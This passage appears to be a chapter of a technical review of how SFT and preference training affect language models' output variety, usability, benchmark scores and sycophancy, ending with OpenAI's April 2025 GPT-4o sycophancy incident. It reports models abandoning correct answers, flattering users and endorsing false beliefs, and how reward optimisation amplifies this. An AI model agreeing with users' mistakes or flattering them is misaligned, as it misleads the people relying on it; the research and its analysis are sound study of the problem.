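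Suppose a model keeps 40% of the base model's variety after SFT on the chatbot's examples and 80% after SFT on the human ones. If PPO then lowers both to about 35%, the examples matter only until RLHF erases the difference, much as the Olmo 3 lines ended at similar levels. If PPO leaves them at 37% and 75%, the examples matter far more than the algorithm. If one copy of the human-trained model keeps its variety under further SFT while another loses it under PPO, the algorithm is responsible, because both copies learned from the same judgements.

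The researchers could train one more copy to test whether the content of those judgements matters. They would randomly shuffle the preference labels before training the reward model, so that its scores no longer reflected what the raters liked. If PPO narrowed this copy just as much, the cause would be optimisation against a fixed score rather than human taste.

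## What feedback training adds to usability

Some part of post-training narrows a model's responses, but post-training as a whole also makes the model much easier to use. To get an answer from a base model, a user has to write the beginning of a document that would probably continue with that answer. To sort a complaint as "billing", "delivery" or "other", for example, they might write out four labeled complaints, then add the new one with its label left blank. A translation would need a different document. After post-training, the user can simply ask for either.

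The URIAL experiments showed that prompted base models can sometimes match tuned ones, but someone has to write and test the examples, which take up space in every prompt. Tuned models also keep to a predictable format, which matters when another program reads the response. A program that expects a single label may fail if the model gives the label and then invents another complaint.

Most people read only one response and have no automatic way to pick the best of ten. For them, a model whose typical response is good is more useful than one whose best response is excellent. Reliability matters more when a task has several steps. If a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes a three-step task 34% of the time, compared with 86% if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time.

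### What InstructGPT's labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues measured this gain in 2022 on requests from customers. Most of their prompts came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story, 12% asked open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% were in English. The test prompts came from customers whose requests did not appear in the training data.

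The labellers had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. Of those surveyed, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

These labellers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other models of the same size.

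| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the labellers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these percentages into differences in score. InstructGPT scores about 1.7 points above GPT-3 and 1.0 above the SFT model, so feedback accounts for more than half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because differences in real preferences may not be additive, and because reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

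The poor results for FLAN and T0 show that training a model on instructions is not enough if they differ from the ones users give. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The comparison could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. First, its customers had written their prompts for a model that follows instructions. The researchers repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Second, the labellers might have been rewarding their own tastes, since their judgements had trained the model. Another group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. But the company hired both groups through the same vendors,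 so this does not show that people in general would agree.

Some of the improvement was in accuracy. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, the SFT model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. The SFT model's answers were true 52% of the time, but about half of those were uninformative. InstructGPT's lead depended on the prompt, though. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its score fell to 32%, not far above the other two.

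### Requests unlike the training examples

A general assistant also has to handle requests that its trainers did not anticipate. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation, though not a fully correct one.

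French and code were both rare in the fine-tuning data, so InstructGPT had apparently learned something more general than how to answer familiar requests. It could draw on abilities GPT-3 already had, since GPT-3 answered the code question correctly about half the time. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often the model generalized this way. They also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages.

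### The alignment tax

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to release models without this training. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 consists of questions about passages, some of them unanswerable, and DROP consists of questions that require counting or arithmetic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how closely the response matches a reference answer.

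| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows their remedy. During reinforcement learning, they also kept training the model to predict pretraining documents, by adding a term to the quantity that training raises:

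$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

Here x is a passage of pretraining text, and γ, which they set at 27.8, is the weight on predicting it well. Adding this term restored the SQuADv2 score, recovered most of the loss in translation, and hardly affected the labellers' preferences. In the paper, InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this term.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the added term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.02 to 2 reduced the reward considerably and still did not recover the lost scores. This is probably because the penalty measures how far the model has moved on its own responses to customers' prompts, whereas the added term trains it directly on other kinds of text.

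The remedy did little for DROP when the prompt contained no examples, where SFT had already caused most of the loss. Some of that loss may reflect a change in how the model words its answers rather than in its ability. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model replies "The age group from 25 to 44 was second", the reply is correct but loses about half the marks for its extra words. Examples in the prompt show the model how short an answer should be, which would explain why the SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP when it was given examples.

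Mixing in pretraining text also preserved some variety. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly each model divided its probability between two sentences that differed only in a gendered pronoun, with 1 bit meaning an even split. Entropy was 0.74 for GPT-3, 0.50 for the SFT model, 0.62 for the plain RLHF model and 0.74 for the RLHF model with pretraining text. The test sentences included no instruction, so the result does not show that the model's answers to requests remained equally varied.

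More recently, researchers have used the same term for the loss of variety in responses. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten responses to each. On average, the base model's responses to a question fell into 9.3 groups of similar answers, and the Instruct model's fell into 3.6. The paper attributes the difference to alignment but doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. It also groups responses by shared pairs of adjacent words, so the same fact stated in different words can count as different answers.

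### Preference training compared with SFT

Recent models allow a more direct comparison of the two stages, though usually with DPO in place of RLHF. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models on formal logic problems with checkable solutions. Its 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. The models differed on fewer than one in 200 of the problems that either solved.

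DPO improved how consistently the models succeeded. At every size, it raised the average success rate and the share of problems solved on all four attempts. The gains were small for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. Its share of problems solved on all four attempts rose by 1.2 percentage points, and its rate of verified correct answers rose by 4.6 points.

Preference training made a larger difference in a test of advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice loses sight of what the user is trying to achieve. One form of this problem affected 52.3% of responses from OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Olmo model, both before and after SFT, but only 13.8% after DPO. Two AI models judged the responses, and the paper claims only an association between preference training and the improvement. Because DPO always came after SFT, the result does not show that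 DPO would have worked without SFT.

*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) reports a similar gain in a system that combines several specialised models as it generates text. Adding a preference stage after SFT made GPT-4o prefer the system's responses to a fine-tuned model's substantially more often. This is weaker evidence of usefulness, because GPT-4o also preferred a model that got most mathematics problems wrong in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues.

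### Reliability and reach

The logic results suggest that post-training can make a model more reliable without greatly extending the range of problems it can solve. In mathematics, some researchers have found that the range shrinks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards rather than human feedback.

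One experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256).

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
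| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Someone who reads one answer is much better off with the trained model. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves a larger share of new problems, including many that it rarely solves on a single attempt. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. These rare successes help only a user who can check the answers.

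The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, while the score on the training problems rose by 16.4. Much of the later training therefore seems to have taught the model to solve the training problems in particular, while reducing its range on others.

Training could improve first-attempt accuracy without greatly narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, the model solved 28.0% of the test problems on the first attempt, about the same as with GRPO after 450 steps, and 69.7% within 256 attempts, 0.6 percentage points more than the base model. That lead is about five of the 821 problems, too few to show that training had expanded the range.

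Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, their base model solved 23 with many attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the working on the hardest problems. The base model had solved six that they could judge clearly, and five of these had at least one sound solution. But on a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed.

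A limit found with current methods need not apply to all reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve, which fits the view that examples can add abilities that a reward cannot.

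The trained models may lose range because habits spread from one question to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tracked how many training questions a model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with how many the base model solved given the same number of samples. The trained model was ahead at first, but by the end it had solved fewer questions than the base model.

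This is surprising, because a question the model has never solved gives it no reward to learn from. If training on one question did not affect the others, the model would treat unsolved questions as the base model does and would do no worse on them. Song and colleagues found that it gave fewer different answers to the unsolved questions than the base model did. Its answers had become more uniform on questions it could solve, and this carried over to the others, making it less likely to find the right answer to them.

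### When a model should always give the same answer

Developers want some of this narrowing. Suppose users ask whether a bridge is open to lorries, and the model's evidence makes "yes" 80% likely. A model that samples its answers in proportion to that likelihood would tell 80% of users "yes" and 20% "no", and each would get a definite answer with no sign of doubt. A better model would tell every user that the bridge is probably open.

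The better answer also leads to better decisions. If the evidence is sound, the sampled answers are right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a user who hears "probably" and acts as if the bridge is open is right 80% of the time. The first model's answers have 0.72 bits of entropy and the second's have none, but the second model gives its users more information. Users of base models often get around this problem by lowering the sampling temperature, but that can cause other problems, such as repetitive text, so a model that gives a sensible answer at normal settings is more convenient.

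This defence depends on the model expressing the right degree of confidence. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. A model that always gives this reply is as consistent as one that always says "probably", but less helpful. Slocum and colleagues also found that ordinary DPO worsened calibration, which is another reason for caution.

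The argument justifies giving everyone the same assessment of a fact, but it does not justify always using the same proof when several are correct. The value of variety depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that rewarding variety improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but worsened them on a set of mathematics problems that each had few solutions. Penalising variety had the opposite effect on both.

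### When users want the spread

Brainstorming is the clearest case where a single best answer is not enough. Suppose 500 pupils each ask for a short story idea, and the model always gives the one that raters liked best. Each pupil may be pleased, but they will all write versions of the same story. A pupil who asks for ten ideas at once may get a varied list, but others who do the same will probably get much the same ten.

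Raters who compare individual responses, like the judge of the Olmo 3 stories, never see how often an idea recurs. A developer who uses such ratings to set the KL penalty may therefore make it too weak for brainstorming. Showing raters several responses from each model side by side would let them account for repetition.

Researchers who use a model in place of human survey respondents want its answers to be as divided as people's. But *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) finds that models tend to keep to one viewpoint even when the prompts describe respondents of different genders, politics or religions.

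*SimBench* (2025) compares models' answers with those of human groups. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions on questions where people mostly agreed, and worse where opinion was divided. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 in the human answers. This pattern would be expected if post-training favours a single best answer, since a model whose answers vary little is accurate when people's answers also vary little.

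*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) examines which training stage causes the loss, using Tulu, a family of models whose developers released each stage. It divides the spread of a model's answers by the spread of people's. SFT reduced this ratio by 0.63, about half its original value, and improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Preference training then raised the ratio by 0.05. This implies that the ratio started at about 1.26, so the base model's answers varied more than people's, and SFT made them vary less than people's.

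Further fine-tuning on real answers from the World Values Survey raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points but narrowed the spread again. The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly, but its answers had only half the spread of human answers. Predicting individual answers conflicts with matching the group's spread for the same reason as in the bridge example. If 60% of a group would answer yes, a model that always says yes is correct for 60% of its members. A model that says yes 60% of the time is correct for only 52%, but it gives a truer picture of the group.

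Skobelev and colleagues had more success, because fine-tuning on survey answers brought their models close to the human level of repetition. The two studies used different models and different measures. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often answers coincide, while the other study measured how far apart they are. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If half of the respondents choose 1 on a ten-point scale and half choose 10, a model whose answers are split equally between 5 and 6 has exactly the same rate of repetition but a ninth of the spread.

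## Whether feedback training makes models agree with their users

A rater comparing two responses may prefer the one that agrees with them, whether or not it is correct, and a model trained on such choices could learn to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. They have measured it in base models, after SFT and after preference training, so their results can be used to test the three views. If optimising for feedback creates sycophancy, base models should hardly show it. If feedback selects behaviour learned in pretraining, base models should already agree with users in some settings. If the training examples matter most, agreement should vary with the data developers used, whatever the algorithm.

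### Two early tests with opposite results

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. In each prompt, a person described themselves and their views, then asked the model to choose between two answers. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the person's views, and agreement rose with model size. Models agreed about as often without RLHF as with it. Perez and colleagues thought pretraining could explain the agreement, since people with similar views often talk to each other online.

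*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with a 2023 test in which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance, about 54% of the time for the original davinci. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed more than 90% of the time.

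One proposed explanation for the conflicting results was that the "zero steps" model was not really a base model. Anthropic had described elsewhere preparing models for RLHF by training them to behave as if a prompt with fourteen sample conversations were always present. The assistant in those conversations was polite and helpful, so a model trained this way might have learned to agree with users before any RLHF. However, when asked about this, Ethan Perez said that the models in the paper had received no such training.

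Differences in measurement do not explain the conflict either. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, whereas Perez and colleagues counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Neither switching to their count nor using wording closer to theirs changed the results much. The two companies' base models may have differed, perhaps because of their pretraining data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

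In an earlier, quicker run, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's text-davinci-001 agreed with the user 60% of the time, while text-davinci-002 did so 95% of the time. OpenAI listed the same training method for both, so the difference may come from the examples they were trained on.

### Deference before the answer, surrender after it

Those results are now dated because researchers can test open models after each stage of training. Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter.

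Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60% and B 15%. C's lead over B is log(60/15), or 1.39. If the suggestion changes these probabilities to 35% and 42%, the lead becomes −0.18, so the suggestion has shifted the lead by 1.57 and changed the model's answer. Now suppose a post-trained model starts with 98% for C and 1% for B, a lead of 4.58. The same shift leaves a lead of 3.01, and the model still favours C by twenty to one. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but a test that counts changed answers would make the second look less sycophantic.

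Post-training made models much firmer, increasing their typical lead two- to twentyfold. But the suggestions that most swayed the base models generally also most swayed their released versions. All the models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions across all the families and four sets of questions. The same suggestion was stronger for the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

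This supports the selection view, but some of the apparent deference to an expert is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared. A sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's opinion.

When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models gave up few of their correct answers. Post-trained models generally gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held most weakly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user's reply instead named a wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of those answers when it came before the question.

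So post-training seems to have made the models more likely to back down in conversation. The stages responsible differed between families. Tülu 3, another family from the Allen Institute, backed down most after SFT and less after DPO, whereas OLMo 2 backed down more after every stage. SFT plausibly has this effect because users in the example conversations mostly object when the assistant has made a mistake, so the model learns to follow an objection with a correction. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

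Their results cover single-letter answers and one objection, not long discussions. They also cite a study by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which smaller base models changed their answers about half the time under a similar challenge, so the claim that base models keep their answers may not hold generally.

### Agreement at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open model families. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues back, at first simply and later with reasons and citations. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues, and a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures habits such as reassuring the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise. Higher percentages in the table mean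 more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
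| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage, which used DPO or a related method, raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT produced most of the increase on ELEPHANT. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy and stress that the SFT models already reached at least 92% of the preference-trained models' scores.

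That percentage understates what preference training added, because SFT's share includes sycophancy that the base model already had. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and DPO accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The largest late increase was in Olmo 3, whose opinion score rose by 11.7 points during training on verifiable rewards, a stage that followed DPO and used no human judgement. Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

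All three base models scored above 70% on opinions, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' result than to nostalgebraist's. But newer pretraining data may contain instructions and chatbot transcripts, so these scores do not show what base models were like in 2022.

The high SycEval scores for base models seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that most base models keep their answers. Both studies include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Tülu 3 was trained. On SycEval, it abandoned 59% of its correct answers when the user argued back. In the multiple-choice test, it mostly kept its answer when the user only objected, but switched about half the time when the user named another answer. This model apparently yields more readily to a specific claim than to simple disagreement.

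A base model is also not always the best starting point for measuring what SFT does. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after midtraining, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore more than doubled the score, though comparing only the base and SFT versions would show a decrease.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of DPO. In Olmo 3 7B, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterwards, whereas Yang and colleagues measured rises of two to four points in the same model. The starting levels may explain part of the gap, because a rate near 80% cannot double the way a rate of 10% can.

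Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT model separately on two parts of the DPO data, one with pairs labelled by a fixed rule and the other with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Training on the rule-labelled pairs led to more agreement. This supports the data view, because the choice of pairs changed the result under the same algorithm. It also suggests that preference training can increase agreement even when no human rater has rewarded it, though GPT-4.1 may have learned some of its preferences from people.

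### Looking for agreement in the training data

To find out which data were responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with agreement. They compared each model's activity at the answer that matched a user's opinion with its activity at the other answer, and averaged the difference over 450 questions. They then measured how strongly each training example activated this pattern.

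On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same in SmolLM3. Preference examples scored higher in Olmo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the sycophantic text models train on is in the SFT data.

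Counting examples is a poor way to compare the two stages because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did. The pairs therefore favoured agreement, and a modest number of them could have a large effect.

The pattern may also capture something other than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", which could indicate a warm tone. When Yang and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern, an AI judge's sycophancy score for SmolLM3 rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but Olmo 3's rose only from 27.2 to 28.0.

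Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may pass on the effects of other models' preference training, because stronger AI assistants wrote many of the training examples.

### What human raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters reward agreement. They used the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset, in which people chose between two responses. For each pair they recorded 23 features, including whether a response was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when the others stay the same.

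Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices. Raters also favored truthful responses, so a reward model trained on their choices would learn two tendencies that conflict whenever a user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues call the incentive to match users only moderate, and their method shows an association without establishing a cause.

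Users are often right, though, and a rater who prefers agreement in those cases is not rewarding flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares preferred and rejected responses in three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

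Human preference data therefore favour agreement, but unevenly and mostly only slightly. Using them to explain a strongly sycophantic model also requires explaining how training could turn a mild preference into a strong tendency.

### From a biased comparison to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Some responses agree with the user and others correct them. The reward model can learn to favour one kind over the other only from comparisons between a response that agrees and one that corrects.

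For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues define the bias as the average of the log-odds:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there are enough data, B equals the reward gap, which is the average reward for responses that agree with the user minus the average for responses that correct the user. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response in every pair, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

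A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when agreeing responses win most of their comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are 0.41 for the tactful responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones. The absurd responses lose so often that they pull the average down to about −0.09, so the reward model would score agreement slightly lower.

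Real raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the error can be before the argument fails. If every preference lies between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is wrong by two percentage points on average, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. A uniform 55% preference for agreement would fall just short of that threshold.

Raters might favour agreement because they like a supportive tone, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person always holds the belief expressed in it. They did not test this.

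### Which way optimisation moves the model

The effect of a reward gap depends on the penalty. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses, weighted by how likely they are, and m₀ the same average over its correcting responses. The RLHF target from the earlier derivation changes the probability of agreement by

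$$\Delta=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The numerator is the covariance between agreement, counted as 1 or 0, and e^(r/β). It is positive when agreeing responses tend to have the larger values, so agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle and fat 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.20 more than every correcting one. At β = 1, m₁ is 1.22 times m₀, and agreement rises to 23%. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 7.4 and agreement rises to 65%, so the model usually endorses the mistake even though only 55% of raters preferred agreement. If 55% had preferred the correction instead, agreement at β = 0.1 would have fallen to about 3%.

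Average rewards can be misleading when rewards vary within each group. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 3. The average correction then scores 0.3. With a strong penalty (β = 2), agreement rises from 20% to 23%, as the averages would suggest. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), it falls to about 4%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the corrections that score 3. The same effect can increase sycophancy if a few flattering responses score exceptionally well.

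The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively protected. That holds for modest ratios of m₁ to m₀. In the first example, a 0.1% chance of agreement would rise to only 0.7% at β = 0.1, but with a reward gap of 1 it would rise to about 96%.

### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses by giving a model opposite instructions. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

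These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but optimising against them could still increase sycophancy overall. Suppose a model starts with 20% agreement on every prompt, and the reward gap is 0.20 in favour of agreement on 35 prompts out of 100 and 0.20 in favour of correction on the rest. At β = 0.1, agreement rises to 65% on the first group and falls to 3% on the second. The average rises from 20% to 25%, because agreement can rise much further from 20% than it can fall.

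Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT model. Choosing from more responses increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model did.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about its cause. The opposite instructions probably changed the tone of the responses as well as their position, and Shapira and colleagues note that the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging style. The experiments also give little evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial assistant, whose developer may use a larger reward model and different data.

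### A penalty on false agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF target, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with such beliefs no more often than the starting model does. They prove that there is only one, and that the penalty it needs is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

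In the example with 65% agreement, λ is 0.20, equal to the reward gap. Subtracting it makes corrections and agreeing responses score equally, so agreement stays at 20%. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of responses within either group, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward within each group. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero.

The guarantee is only that agreement will not rise. If SFT has already produced a model that endorses half of its users' mistakes, the corrected model may keep doing so. Developers also need an automatic way to detect agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to imply that a belief is correct without saying so.

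Developers must also know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would push the model to contradict users who are right. If they know the facts that well, they could reward accuracy directly. The penalty would be more useful if a detector trained on clear cases also worked on doubtful ones. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used in choosing the best of several responses.

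### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

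OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, more specific account was that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

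Changing the weights can have this effect even if each signal scores responses as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing response, and user ratings score it 0.8 points below. The correction's combined reward is then 0.19 points higher with weights of 90% and 10%, but 0.03 points lower with weights of 70% and 30%. At β = 0.1, a starting model that agrees 20% of the time would move to about 4% under the first weighting and 25% under the second. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.

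Shapira and colleagues would also expect user ratings to be the most biased kind of feedback, because users rate responses to their own prompts. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in whether it is good, while a hired rater may have none.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar judgements. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good.

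The incident is evidence that how feedback is chosen and weighted can make a widely used assistant noticeably more sycophantic. It does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because each update involved new post-training, which at OpenAI also includes SFT. OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change "may have played a part". Training the same update without the user ratings would show how much they contributed.

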